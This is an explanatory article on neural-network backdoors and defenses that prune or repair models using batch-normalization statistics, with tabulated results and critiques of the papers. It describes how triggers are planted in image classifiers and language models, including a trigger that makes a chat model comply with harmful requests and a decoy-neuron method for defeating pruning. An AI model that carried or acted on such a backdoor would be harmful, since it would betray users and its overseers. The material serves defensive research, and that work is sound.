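# Batch-normalization statistics as a signal for removing backdoors, and their absence in transformers

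## Backdoors, neurons and what batch normalization stores

A backdoor is behavior that someone trained into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. Batch normalization is a layer, common in image classifiers, that rescales values inside the network and saves a running mean and variance for each channel. Several defenses use these saved statistics to look for signs of a backdoor, because the poisoned training examples contributed to them. Transformers, the networks behind language models, normalize differently and don't save such statistics.

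### A sticker and a phrase

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built what became a standard example of a backdoor in an image classifier. They started with a detector that sorts U.S. traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. To its training data they added copies of stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom, and labeled these copies "speed limit". The resulting network classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, compared with 90.0% for the same network trained without the altered images. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%. The network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labeled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

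In a language model, the trigger is usually a piece of text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small open models to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the model agrees with the user when the phrase is present, so it answers Quito to the same question. The task is synthetic, so the case illustrates the mechanism but does not show how large systems behave.

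Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted other kinds of triggers. Some made models write gibberish, some switched the output from English to German, and some made a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers can also study a harmless trigger in Gaperon-8B, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). During pretraining, its developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French.

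### How to measure a backdoor

The poisoning rate, ρ, is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, and it varies enormously between experiments. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, added a triggered copy of every training image to their traffic-sign data, which makes ρ one half. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defenses on image classifiers, used five rates from 0.1% to 10%. A far smaller share can be enough for text. Souly and colleagues backdoored a model of 13 billion parameters with 250 documents, or 0.00016% of its training tokens. They found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share. The share matters a great deal to a defense that looks for the poison in an average over training data, because clean examples dilute the contribution of the poisoned ones.

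Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker needs both to be high, since the model's owner would notice low clean accuracy. For the yellow square, ASR is 90.3% and clean accuracy is 89.3%.

The definitions of clean accuracy and ASR vary slightly from paper to paper. Khilar defines clean accuracy as the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, which is about 0.88. In the language-switching experiments of Souly and colleagues, it is the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English, so a model could score perfectly while writing poor English. Some attacks have no target label and only try to cause errors. For these, Liu and colleagues define ASR as one minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy, so any error on a triggered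 input raises it.

### What the defender has

Wu and colleagues sort defenses into those that act on the data before training, those that act during training, and those that act on the finished model. Most existing methods, including the batch-norm defenses, belong to the last group. In this setting, the defender has received a trained model that may contain a backdoor (the suspect model) and can read its weights and run it. The defender usually also has a small set of clean examples. The fine-tuning methods in *BackdoorBench* get 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes.

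The defender does not have the poisoned training set or the trigger, and often cannot be sure that a trigger exists. The defender may still have the original data, however. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues describe, a user without enough computing power sends data to a training service and gets weights back, but never sees what the service added to the data. Testing the returned model on held-out examples does not reveal the backdoor, because those examples are clean and the attacker took care to preserve accuracy on clean data.

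The aim in this position is to purify the suspect model, which means disabling its backdoor while preserving its ordinary abilities. A purified model should have an ASR near zero and a clean accuracy close to what it was before.

### The first backdoor neurons

The idea that a backdoor sits in particular neurons dates back to *BadNets*. In the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active when the trigger was in the picture and inactive otherwise. They used this to strengthen the attack. In one experiment, a user retrained the backdoored network for Swedish signs, and its accuracy on triggered signs was 61.6%. When the attacker multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 100 before the retraining, that accuracy fell to 30.8%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%.

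A year later Liu and colleagues turned the observation into a defense. Their networks used ReLU, a nonlinear function that outputs zero for any negative input, so a neuron can be off, or dormant. The defender runs clean inputs through the suspect model and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average, and stops when accuracy on clean validation data drops below a chosen limit.

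Pruning first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the attack collapses while clean accuracy holds. Further pruning starts to remove neurons that clean inputs need. With the loss of clean accuracy limited to 4%, ASR fell from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a speech backdoor, and from 98% to 35% for the traffic-sign backdoor. The attacks weakened only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer, so these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

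The same paper showed how to defeat this defense. An attacker who expects pruning can train a clean network, remove its dormant neurons, train the remaining network on poisoned data, and then put the removed neurons back with lowered biases so that they stay dormant. The defender then prunes these decoys instead of the neurons that carry the backdoor. On the face network, pruning did not lower ASR until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

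Liu and colleagues responded with fine-pruning, which prunes the network first and then retrains it briefly on clean data. Retraining alone can leave a backdoor intact, because clean inputs do not activate its neurons and so gradient descent does not change them. Pruning removes those neurons, and retraining changes any neurons that a backdoor shares with normal behavior. Against the original speech attack, fine-pruning left an ASR of 2%, compared with 44% for retraining alone. Against the attacker who expects pruning, it left 0%. The ASR remained higher for the traffic-sign backdoors, at 29% and 37%.

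Fine-pruning is mostly of historical interest here. The paper that introduced it showed that a backdoor neuron need not be dormant on clean inputs. A backdoor can depend on how strongly a shared neuron fires, or it can suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. More broadly, a backdoor neuron is one whose removal markedly weakens the backdoor, whether or not it is dormant on clean inputs.

Another weakness is that the defender has only one measurement of each neuron, its average activation on clean data, and nothing to compare it with. The defender therefore has to guess that the backdoor neurons are the ones with the lowest averages. A second measurement of the same neurons, made on the attacker's training data, would allow a comparison, and networks with batch normalization happen to store one.

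### What a batch-norm layer computes

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) set out to speed up training. As a network learns, the inputs to each layer drift because the layers beneath keep changing. Their method holds the mean and variance of those inputs steady, which let an image classifier match its original accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

The batch-normalization layer sits just before the nonlinear function g. An ordinary layer with inputs u, weights W and biases b computes g(Wu + b), while a normalized one computes g(BN(Wu)). The statistics therefore describe pre-activations, the values of neurons before g is applied, whereas *Fine-Pruning* averaged values after ReLU had set the negative ones to zero. Each channel has its own statistics. A channel is one neuron in a fully connected layer, and the output of one filter at every position in the image in a convolutional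 layer. For convolutional layers, batch normalization pools values across positions as well as images, so 32 images with an 8 × 8 map supply 2,048 values per channel.

Training proceeds in small batches of examples. Let x₁ to xₘ be the values of one channel in one batch. The layer computes their mean and variance, normalizes each value, and then rescales it:

μ = (x₁ + … + xₘ) / m

σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (xₘ − μ)²) / m

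x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its weights, and can use them to undo the normalization where that is useful. If γ equals the standard deviation and β equals the mean, the layer outputs the original values.

This will not do at inference, when the output for one picture should not depend on which other pictures happen to share its batch. So the layer needs a fixed mean and variance. Ioffe and Szegedy obtained them by averaging over many training batches once training was over, with each variance multiplied by m/(m − 1), the usual correction for a sample. They also mentioned moving averages, which is what PyTorch, a widely used software library, maintains by default. Writing M for the running mean, V for the running variance and a for a weight called momentum, each training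 batch causes this update:

M ← (1 − a)M + aμ

V ← (1 − a)V + aσ² · m/(m − 1)

PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* sets a, which it calls momentum, to 0.1 by default and starts M at 0 and V at 1. MindSpore's *Function Differences with torch.nn.BatchNorm2d* lists a default momentum of 0.9, because MindSpore uses the word for the weight on the old value. This difference can mislead anyone who moves between libraries.

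Suppose a channel has stored values M = 2 and V = 1, and a batch of five images has pre-activations 1, 2, 3, 2 and 7, where the 7 comes from an image with the trigger. The batch mean is 3. The squared deviations sum to 22, so the variance is 4.4 for normalizing the batch and 5.5 after the correction. The new running mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, and the new running variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1.45. If the fifth image had been an ordinary one with the value 2, they would have been 2.0 and 0.95, so the triggered image raised the running mean by 0.1 and the running variance by 0.5.

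At inference the layer computes y = γ(x − M)/√(V + ε) + β, with M and V held constant. With γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the triggered value of 7 becomes about 3.4 in the training batch above, but about 6.6 at inference with M = 2.1 and V = 1.45.

The layer thus handles numbers with very different histories, and the defenses depend on keeping them apart.

| | Learned parameters | Stored statistics | Batch statistics |
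|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | γ, β | M, V | μ, σ² |
| Values in the example | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.1 and 1.45 | 3 and 4.4 |
| Where they come from | gradient descent on the training loss | running average over training batches | the current batch |
| Part of the saved model | yes | yes | no |
| Role at inference | scale and shift | normalize | none |

PyTorch labels γ and β "parameters" and M and V "buffers". Gradients don't update buffers, so M and V are not optimized and only track the data that passes through the model. This makes them a training record of how neurons behaved on the training data, including the poisoned examples. The defender can get a clean reference by running clean examples through the suspect model and computing a fresh μ and σ² for the same channels. The BNP method prunes the neurons whose record and reference differ most. LayerNorm and RMSNorm, the usual normalizations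 in language models, keep no such record, so even a defender with plenty of clean text has no training statistics to compare against.

M and V also mostly reflect the last few batches of training. With a momentum of 0.1, a batch keeps 0.9ⁿ of its original weight after n further batches, so the last 22 batches account for about 90% of M and V, and a batch from the first day of a long training run has no measurable influence. If the attacker has scattered the poisoned examples at random, the final batches will contain roughly the same proportion of them as the whole training set. At a poisoning rate of 0.1% and 100 images per batch, that is about two triggered images in the last 22 batches.

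The stored statistics are also easy to destroy. PyTorch updates the buffers on every forward pass in training mode, even when no gradient step follows, and after 44 batches of clean data less than 1% of the original values remains. A defender who wants to use the statistics has to copy them before any fine-tuning. Some defenders may never receive them. Ioffe and Szegedy point out that the whole layer reduces at inference to a single linear function, with slope γ/√(V + ε) and intercept β − γM/√(V + ε). If a supplier ships the model in that merged form, the defender gets two numbers per channel instead of four and cannot recover M and V from them.

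## Finding backdoor neurons from their pre-activation distributions

A defender who still has M and V can compare them with statistics from clean images. Every channel will differ somewhat, if only because the clean sample is small, so the defender needs a reason to expect larger differences in backdoor neurons and a rule for how large a difference justifies removing a neuron. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) supplied both in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*. They proposed entropy-based pruning (EP) for defenders who have the poisoned training data, and batch-norm statistics-based pruning (BNP) for those who have only the suspect model and some clean images.

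### Two populations in one neuron

Zheng and colleagues define a backdoor neuron by an experiment that requires the trigger. Someone who knows the trigger can add it to a set of images, keep the correct labels, and compute the model's cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the correct labels little probability. This backdoor loss stays high as long as the backdoor works. Pruning one neuron and computing the loss again gives that neuron's sensitivity to the backdoor:

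α = L(F) − L(F₋ₖ)

Here L is the backdoor loss, F is the suspect model, and F₋ₖ is that model without neuron k. Every neuron whose α exceeds a chosen threshold counts as a backdoor neuron. A defender without the trigger cannot compute α, so EP and BNP have to predict it from the neuron's values.

Zheng and colleagues trained a backdoored network on CIFAR-10 and ran 1,000 images through it, with and without the trigger. The histograms of pre-activations for clean and triggered images nearly coincided in an ordinary neuron but formed two separate peaks in a typical backdoor neuron. They used pre-activations because ReLU would distort the distribution. A convolutional channel has one value for each position in the image, and they took the largest.

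They turned this picture into an assumption about every neuron in the network. Over the poisoned training set, a neuron's pre-activation x follows a mixture of two Gaussians:

x ~ (1 − ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ̂, σ̂²)

The first Gaussian describes clean images, the second triggered ones, and ρ is the poisoning rate. The means μ and μ̂ are far apart in a backdoor neuron, but in all other neurons they are almost equal, as are the variances. A central-limit argument about wide networks with random weights justifies the Gaussian shape, which holds only approximately after training. Zheng and colleagues based the rest of the assumption on observation and state that their methods work only where it holds.

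The assumption links two properties that may not occur together. A neuron might respond strongly to the trigger but have little effect on later layers, which would give it separate peaks and a low sensitivity. A neuron might also matter a great deal to the backdoor even though its value shifts only slightly. Scatter plots that Zheng and colleagues made for a few middle layers support the assumption, since the most sensitive neurons did have unusual distributions. The plots also contained false positives, neurons with unusual distributions that hardly affected the backdoor.

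Experiments in *UNIT* (2024) give some independent support. The researchers used an attribution tool to pick the 1% of neurons in the twelfth layer of a ResNet-18 that mattered most for triggered images, then compared those neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. The clean and triggered activations were separated in a backdoored model but indistinguishable in a clean one. Because the tool picked neurons for their importance to triggered images, the experiment shows that some neurons in a backdoored model have this separation but provides little evidence about the rest.

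Some evidence also suggests that the division is less sharp than the assumption requires. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) discusses CLP, a pruning method that ranks channels by their weights alone. CLP's developers measured how much each channel's activation changed when they added the trigger. Most channels changed to some degree, and the sizes of the changes did not fall into two clusters. If this is typical, any threshold will leave some of the backdoor in place or remove some neurons needed to classify clean images.

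### EP: entropy on the poisoned data

Suppose the defender has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which examples carry the trigger. Several earlier methods try to find those examples from the features in the next-to-last layer, so the defender can delete them and retrain. With EP, the defender instead trains a backdoored network on the whole set and then prunes the neurons that separate the examples into two groups.

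EP detects such neurons by their differential entropy, which for a density p is

h = −∫ p(z) ln p(z) dz

Differential entropy is high when probability is spread out and low when it is concentrated in narrow regions. Among distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. The defender therefore standardizes each neuron's pre-activations, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that every neuron has variance 1. A neuron with Gaussian pre-activations then has an entropy of ½ ln(2πe), or about 1.42 nats, and a neuron with any other distribution has a lower entropy.

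Standardizing a mixture of two separated peaks lowers its entropy because the distance between the peaks inflates the variance. Take a neuron whose values have mean 0 on clean images and mean 5 on triggered ones, with variance 1 in both cases and a poisoning rate of 10%. The variance of the mixture is 3.25, so standardizing shrinks each peak to 0.55 of its original width, which lowers the entropy by ½ ln 3.25, or about 0.59 nats. Uncertainty about which peak a value belongs to adds back about 0.32 nats. The neuron's entropy is therefore about 0.27 nats below that of a standard Gaussian.

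Typical entropies differ from layer to layer, so EP sets a separate threshold in each. If h̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the entropies in a layer, EP prunes every neuron with

h < h̄ − u·s

The number u is the only setting to choose. Pruning a neuron means setting the weights of its filter to zero.

A neuron may have an unusual pre-activation distribution for harmless reasons. For example, one that responds to wheels could show two peaks on clean images of cars and horses, and EP has no clean reference for checking whether the peaks are harmless. It relies on such neurons being too few, or their distributions too mildly unusual, to stand out from the rest of the layer.

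EP needs only pre-activations on poisoned data, so it does not use M and V either, although Wu and colleagues list it among the methods that draw on a model's batch-norm layers. The defender has the poisoned data and can directly measure the pre-activation distributions that the batch-norm layer only summarizes.

### BNP: stored statistics against clean images

The defender does not have the poisoned data, so they can observe only the first peak, which clean images produce. But the batch-norm layer recorded the mean and variance of the whole mixture during training, and the second peak affected both.

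The size of the effect follows from the mixture assumption. The stored mean is the weighted average of the two means:

M = (1 − ρ)μ + ρμ̂

For the variance, start with the average of x², which is (1 − ρ)(σ² + μ²) + ρ(σ̂² + μ̂²), and subtract M². The terms in μ and μ̂ combine into one square:

V = (1 − ρ)σ² + ρσ̂² + ρ(1 − ρ)(μ̂ − μ)²

The first two terms average the variances within the groups, and the last comes from the distance between their means. In the batch of five images from the first section, the clean values 1, 2, 3 and 2 have mean 2 and variance 0.5, the single triggered value is 7, and ρ is one fifth. The formulas give a mean of 3 and a variance of 4.4, as before.

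The defender's clean images supply μ and σ² for each channel. To reduce the comparison to one number, Zheng and colleagues treat both pairs of statistics as Gaussians and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

D = ½ ln(V/σ²) + (σ² + (μ − M)²)/(2V) − ½

In this comparison, the clean sample is the reference and the stored values are contaminated. These roles are easy to reverse because values saved with a model look like a standard, while a fresh batch of images looks like what is being tested.

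The pruning rule mirrors the one for EP. With D̄ and s as the mean and standard deviation of the divergences in a layer, BNP removes every neuron with

D > D̄ + u·s

BNP involves no retraining and uses the images only to estimate μ and σ². If the trigger doesn't change a neuron's pre-activations, the neuron's stored and clean statistics agree even if its distribution isn't Gaussian, so BNP keeps the wheel detector that EP might wrongly flag.

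A rule based on outliers can remove only a limited fraction of a layer. In any set of numbers, at most 1/(1 + u²) of them can be u or more standard deviations above the mean, so with u = 3 BNP can never remove more than a tenth of a layer. This limit protects clean accuracy when the estimates are poor, but a backdoor spread evenly over a fifth of a layer would partly survive.

Zheng and colleagues note that the mixture assumption concerns the largest value in each channel's map, whereas M and V average over all positions. This mismatch weakens the signal in convolutional layers, because a small patch in a corner changes only a few positions in the early layers. If it changes a share q of them, the triggered values make up about ρq of the averaged values, which can be far below ρ.

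BNP needs the stored statistics only because its user lacks the poisoned data. BackdoorBench includes a variant, *defense.mbns*, that computes the KL divergence between clean and poisoned data at each normalization layer, using the poisoned examples in place of M and V.

### How the signal shrinks with the poisoning rate

The neuron with means 0 and 5 and unit variances shows how much BNP depends on ρ. The table gives the neuron's stored statistics at three poisoning rates and their divergence from the clean distribution. The last column gives the number of independent clean values at which sampling error alone would produce a divergence this large.

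| ρ | M | V | Divergence D | Clean values at which noise equals D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 3.25 | 0.28 | about 4 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.012 | about 80 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 1.025 | 0.00016 | about 6,100 |

The divergence falls by a factor of 23 from the first row to the second and by a factor of 76 from the second to the third. At low rates it is roughly proportional to ρ², for a simple reason. Write d for the distance between the two means. The trigger shifts the stored mean by ρd and the stored variance by about ρd², and for small shifts the divergence is half the square of the first plus a quarter of the square of the second:

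D ≈ ρ²(d²/2 + d⁴/4)

With d = 5, the variance accounts for more than 90% of the divergence, so a defense that compared only the means would miss most of the signal. Because of the fourth power, the divergence also depends strongly on the distance between the peaks. At a poisoning rate of 1%, moving the triggered mean from 5 to 10 raises the divergence from 0.012 to about 0.1, while moving it to 2 lowers the divergence to about 0.0006.

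Sampling error limits how small a signal can be detected. With n independent clean values, the errors in the estimated mean and variance each add about 1/(2n) to the expected divergence, so even a neuron that the trigger does not affect will show a divergence of about 1/n. For 500 values that is 0.002, which is far below the signal at 10% poisoning, one sixth of the signal at 1%, and twelve times the signal at 0.1%.

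BNP prunes a neuron only if its divergence is well above the average produced by sampling noise. If the stored and clean statistics differed only by sampling error, the divergences in a layer would have a mean of 1/n and a standard deviation of about 1/n, so a threshold with u = 3 would be near 4/n, or 0.008 for 500 values. The example neuron would narrowly exceed this threshold at 1% poisoning but would be undetectable at 0.1%. About 2% of unaffected neurons would also exceed it by chance, and BNP would prune them. A convolutional channel supplies many values per image, which lowers the noise, but by less than the number of values suggests because neighboring positions are correlated.

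The entropy gap that EP uses shrinks more slowly. For the same neuron, it falls from about 0.27 nats at 10% poisoning to about 0.06 at 1%, a factor of about five. EP can also estimate its quantities from the whole training set, so in principle it should handle rare triggers better.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with batch normalization. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes and larger images. The poisoning rate was 10%. The defender had 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. The researchers set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for Tiny-ImageNet and did not adjust it for individual attacks.

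The attacks used different kinds of triggers. BadNets uses a small patch. Its all-to-one version sends every triggered image to the same class, and its all-to-all version sends triggered images from each class to the next class. Blended overlays a faint second picture, Refool adds what looks like a reflection in glass, and WaNet slightly warps the image. The clean-label attack leaves all labels correct and puts its trigger on images of the target class. IAB and SSBA generate a different trigger for each image.

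For comparison, Zheng and colleagues ran several older defenses, including fine-tuning and fine-pruning. The two strongest on CIFAR-10 were neural attention distillation (NAD), which retrains the suspect model using a fine-tuned copy as a guide, and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which perturbs neurons and prunes those that most easily cause errors. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, in percent, before and after each defense.

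| Attack | No defense | NAD | ANP | EP | BNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 100.00 | 2.43 | 3.53 | 0.86 | 1.60 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.89 | 2.06 | 86.22 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Clean-label | 98.83 | 15.31 | 11.76 | 0.91 | 7.03 |
| WaNet | 99.67 | 3.05 | 0.51 | 2.80 | 3.39 |
| Blended | 99.62 | 1.61 | 5.03 | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Refool | 98.40 | 6.74 | 26.96 | 8.90 | 6.48 |
| IAB | 97.91 | 19.45 | 10.61 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

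These results are good, but weaker than Zheng and colleagues describe. They write that both methods brought ASR below 1%, but in their own figures, EP did so for four of the seven attacks and BNP for two. Both methods preserved clean accuracy clearly better than the older ones, losing less than one percentage point against every attack, while NAD lost up to 3.6 points and ANP up to 4.3.

The comparison with ANP deserves some caution. Wu and colleagues' *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), which introduced ANP, reports an ASR below 5% for every attack it tested, even with only 50 clean images. Zheng and colleagues gave ANP ten times as many images and found much higher ASRs. Different attacks and pruning thresholds may each explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues found that the threshold strongly affects both the ASR and the clean accuracy of ANP.

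On Tiny-ImageNet, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD often failed outright. Against WaNet, for example, NAD left an ASR of 99.98% and ANP left 86.98%, compared with 0.02% for EP and 0.01% for BNP. The two new methods, EP and BNP, also reduced ASR to below 1% against the clean-label attack, Blended, IAB and SSBA. The BadNets figures are less useful because the ASRs for EP and BNP match those on CIFAR-10 to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

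Refool was the exception. EP reduced its attack success rate from 80.61% to 17.07% and BNP reduced it to 23.79%, while ANP reduced it to 0.21% but lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy. The paper nevertheless claims that EP and BNP completely removed the backdoor on this collection without affecting accuracy. The claim about accuracy is also too strong, because BNP lost about two points against Blended and SSBA.

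Zheng and colleagues suspect that the clean and triggered distributions lie closer together under Refool than under the other attacks. For the example neuron at 10% poisoning, reducing the distance between the means from 5 to 2 lowers the divergence from 0.28 to about 0.04.

Results were similar on a second architecture, WideResNet-28-1, again with CIFAR-10. After BNP, every attack had an ASR of at most 4.3%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. After EP, the clean-label attack still had an ASR of 10.24%.

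BNP is also fast because it requires no training. It only runs the clean images forward through the network and evaluates a formula for each channel. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, it took 0.39 seconds, compared with 10.69 for EP, 12.35 for fine-tuning, 22.08 for NAD and 25.68 for ANP. Zheng and colleagues measured these times on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

These results cover only ASR and clean accuracy, which don't measure whether a purified network classifies triggered images correctly. A traffic-sign network might stop reading a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit and still fail to read it as a stop sign. Wu and colleagues separately measured the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. They found that defenses generally restored the true class less well on datasets with more classes.

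### Fewer poisoned examples, fewer clean images

A poisoning rate of 10% favors BNP, because its signal shrinks with ρ². Zheng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests at 5% and 1%. The table shows the ASR in percent before and after BNP, with u still at 3.

| Attack | ρ = 1% | ρ = 5% | ρ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-all | 88.57 → 7.99 | 92.78 → 5.64 | 93.89 → 0.72 |
| Clean-label | attack failed | 92.23 → 12.06 | 98.83 → 7.03 |
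| WaNet | 46.82 → 1.24 | 94.55 → 1.78 | 99.67 → 3.39 |
| Refool | 99.59 → 21.22 | 97.98 → 2.08 | 98.40 → 6.48 |
| IAB | 64.00 → 4.19 | 65.50 → 2.14 | 97.91 → 0.64 |

Two attacks are missing because their entries at 1% look like copying errors. For BadNets all-to-one, the accuracy and ASR after BNP are identical to those for ordinary fine-tuning in the main results. For Blended, the accuracy and ASR before any defense are the same as at 10%.

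Three of the attacks fit the prediction that BNP should get worse as the poison gets rarer. The attack success rate after BNP rises steadily for all-to-all BadNets and IAB as the poisoning rate falls, and the clean-label attack is harder to remove at 5% than at 10%. WaNet shows the opposite trend, though it was also a much weaker attack at 1%. BNP does best against Refool at 5% and worst at 1%, where the attack still succeeds on more than a fifth of the triggered images. EP did no better at 1%, with a success rate of 24.08%. That counts against the idea that EP works well against rare triggers, at least when the two distributions overlap.

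The loss of clean accuracy also grew as the poisoning rate fell. Against Refool, BNP lost 0.55 points at 10% poisoning and 2.1 points at 1%, and against all-to-all BadNets the loss rose from 0.35 to 1.6 points. This is expected of a threshold that adapts to its layer. When the backdoor neurons no longer stand out, the rule still prunes the neurons with the largest divergences, and more of those are neurons the network needs to classify clean images.

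BNP did not collapse at 1%, though the 23-fold fall in the example might suggest it would. Real backdoor neurons may have peaks more than five standard deviations apart, which would make them much easier to detect. However, the experiments did not go below 1%, where the ρ² law has its most severe effect.

Zheng and colleagues varied the number of clean images from 10 to 500 at 10% poisoning, and ten were enough for BNP to remove BadNets, the clean-label attack and Blended. Larger samples made the results more stable between draws but did not improve the average, except for Refool, which clearly needed more images. This fits the estimate of sampling noise, which is about 0.1 for ten independent values. That is below the signal of a well-separated neuron at 10% poisoning but above that of a neuron whose peaks overlap. It would also obscure the signal of the example neuron at 1% poisoning, so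 the result with ten images should not carry over to lower poisoning rates.

### How many neurons carry the backdoor

To measure how precisely EP, BNP and ANP target backdoor neurons, Zheng and colleagues also adjusted each method's threshold until ASR just fell below 10%, then counted the pruned neurons. For all-to-one BadNets, the counts were 2 for EP, 3 for BNP and 4 for ANP, in a network with several thousand channels. For Blended, they were 2, 2 and 27. For all-to-all BadNets, they were 7, 10 and 235, and clean accuracy fell to 80% with ANP.

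Other backdoors were harder to isolate. For the clean-label attack, EP removed 19 neurons, BNP 71 and ANP 256. For Refool, BNP removed 6, EP 79 and ANP 186. For WaNet, ANP removed 3, BNP 13 and EP 43.

Refool had a high ASR in the other tests, but with the right threshold, BNP could remove most of its backdoor at 10% poisoning by pruning six neurons, so the ranking by divergence was good. Zheng and colleagues found that threshold by watching the ASR, which a defender without the trigger cannot measure. Such a defender can only lower u until clean accuracy starts to fall, much as in fine-pruning, or use a default.

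*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) reports neuron counts for twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. It similarly concludes that only a few neurons carry the backdoor and that complex attacks, such as clean-label poisoning and WaNet, tend to involve more of them. The clean-label counts of Zheng and colleagues agree with this, but ANP needed to prune only three neurons against WaNet. These counts depend on how the method ranks neurons as well as on the backdoor, because pruning by a poor ranking removes many irrelevant neurons before it reaches the right ones.

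### Evidence from other groups

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct independent test of EP and BNP, in a benchmark of 11,492 pairings of attack and defense. Both methods' results varied widely across attacks, and Wu and colleagues infer that the distributions the methods rely on change considerably with the trigger and the poisoning rate. These results are less favorable than those in the original paper, where a single default for u handled most attacks at a 10% poisoning rate. The benchmark includes poisoning rates as low as 0.1%, where, under the ρ² law, BNP has almost nothing to detect.

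The two groups' results also differ on larger images. Wu and colleagues found that most defenses scored much lower on Tiny-ImageNet than on the three small-image datasets. In the original tests, six attacks were run on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. BNP left a lower ASR on Tiny-ImageNet against four of them and a higher one only against Refool. The doubtful BadNets figures are the same on both datasets.

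Choosing the threshold u remains difficult in practice. Zheng and colleagues say their methods are robust to the choice of u and show that a fairly wide range of values works for most attacks. Wu and colleagues, however, found that EP's pruning threshold very strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy. BackdoorBench's BNP code, *defense.bnp*, evaluates a range of u values and saves a plot of the results, along with the result for one fixed value. The plot is convenient for research, where the ASR curve is visible, but a defender in the field would see only the accuracy curve.

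In their survey, Dunnett and colleagues argue more basically that there is limited evidence that the divergence between stored and clean statistics cleanly separates the filters in every layer. The original paper illustrates this divergence with a single backdoor neuron and does not show how the divergences are distributed across all layers. The scatter plots cover only a few layers, so they only partly resolve the objection. Dunnett and colleagues also tested sixteen defenses in 122,236 experiments and found that most newer methods did not substantially improve on two early ones in overall performance or consistency.

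A more recent paper, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), reports that its pruning method, which learns which parts of the network to mask, outperforms fine-pruning in a range of difficult settings, including those with little clean data. It contrasts this result with earlier findings that newer pruning methods rarely beat fine-pruning consistently. Because the improvement comes from a learned mask, it does not strengthen the case for choosing neurons by their stored statistics.

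## Repairing a model through its batch-norm values

BNP uses M and V as evidence of poisoning, and removes the neurons whose stored statistics differ from clean ones. M and V also set the zero point and scale of every channel at inference, so a defender can change them to repair a model, or use them in other calculations without looking for poison.

### Shifting triggered inputs back

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, start from an observation much like that of Zheng and colleagues: a trigger shifts the values of internal neurons in a consistent direction. Their method, Batch Normalization Alteration (BNA), reverses the shift by adjusting M and the standard deviation √V until images with the trigger produce the same distribution of values as clean images. It leaves the weights, γ and β unchanged.

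The defender has no triggered images, so BNA first estimates the trigger. For each ordered pair of classes, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign clean images of the first class to the second. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the change for the attacker's pair is unusually small, and an outlier test flags that pair. But in the all-to-all BadNets attack, the test also flagged a pair the attacker had not used, and Li and colleagues needed a further check to discard it.

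The defender then adds the estimated trigger to clean images and records two histograms for each neuron. One shows its values on the clean images in the unaltered suspect model, and the other its values on the same images with the trigger. A transformation with four adjustable numbers has to bring the second histogram into line with the first:

h(z) = max(min((z − a)/b, c₁), c₀)

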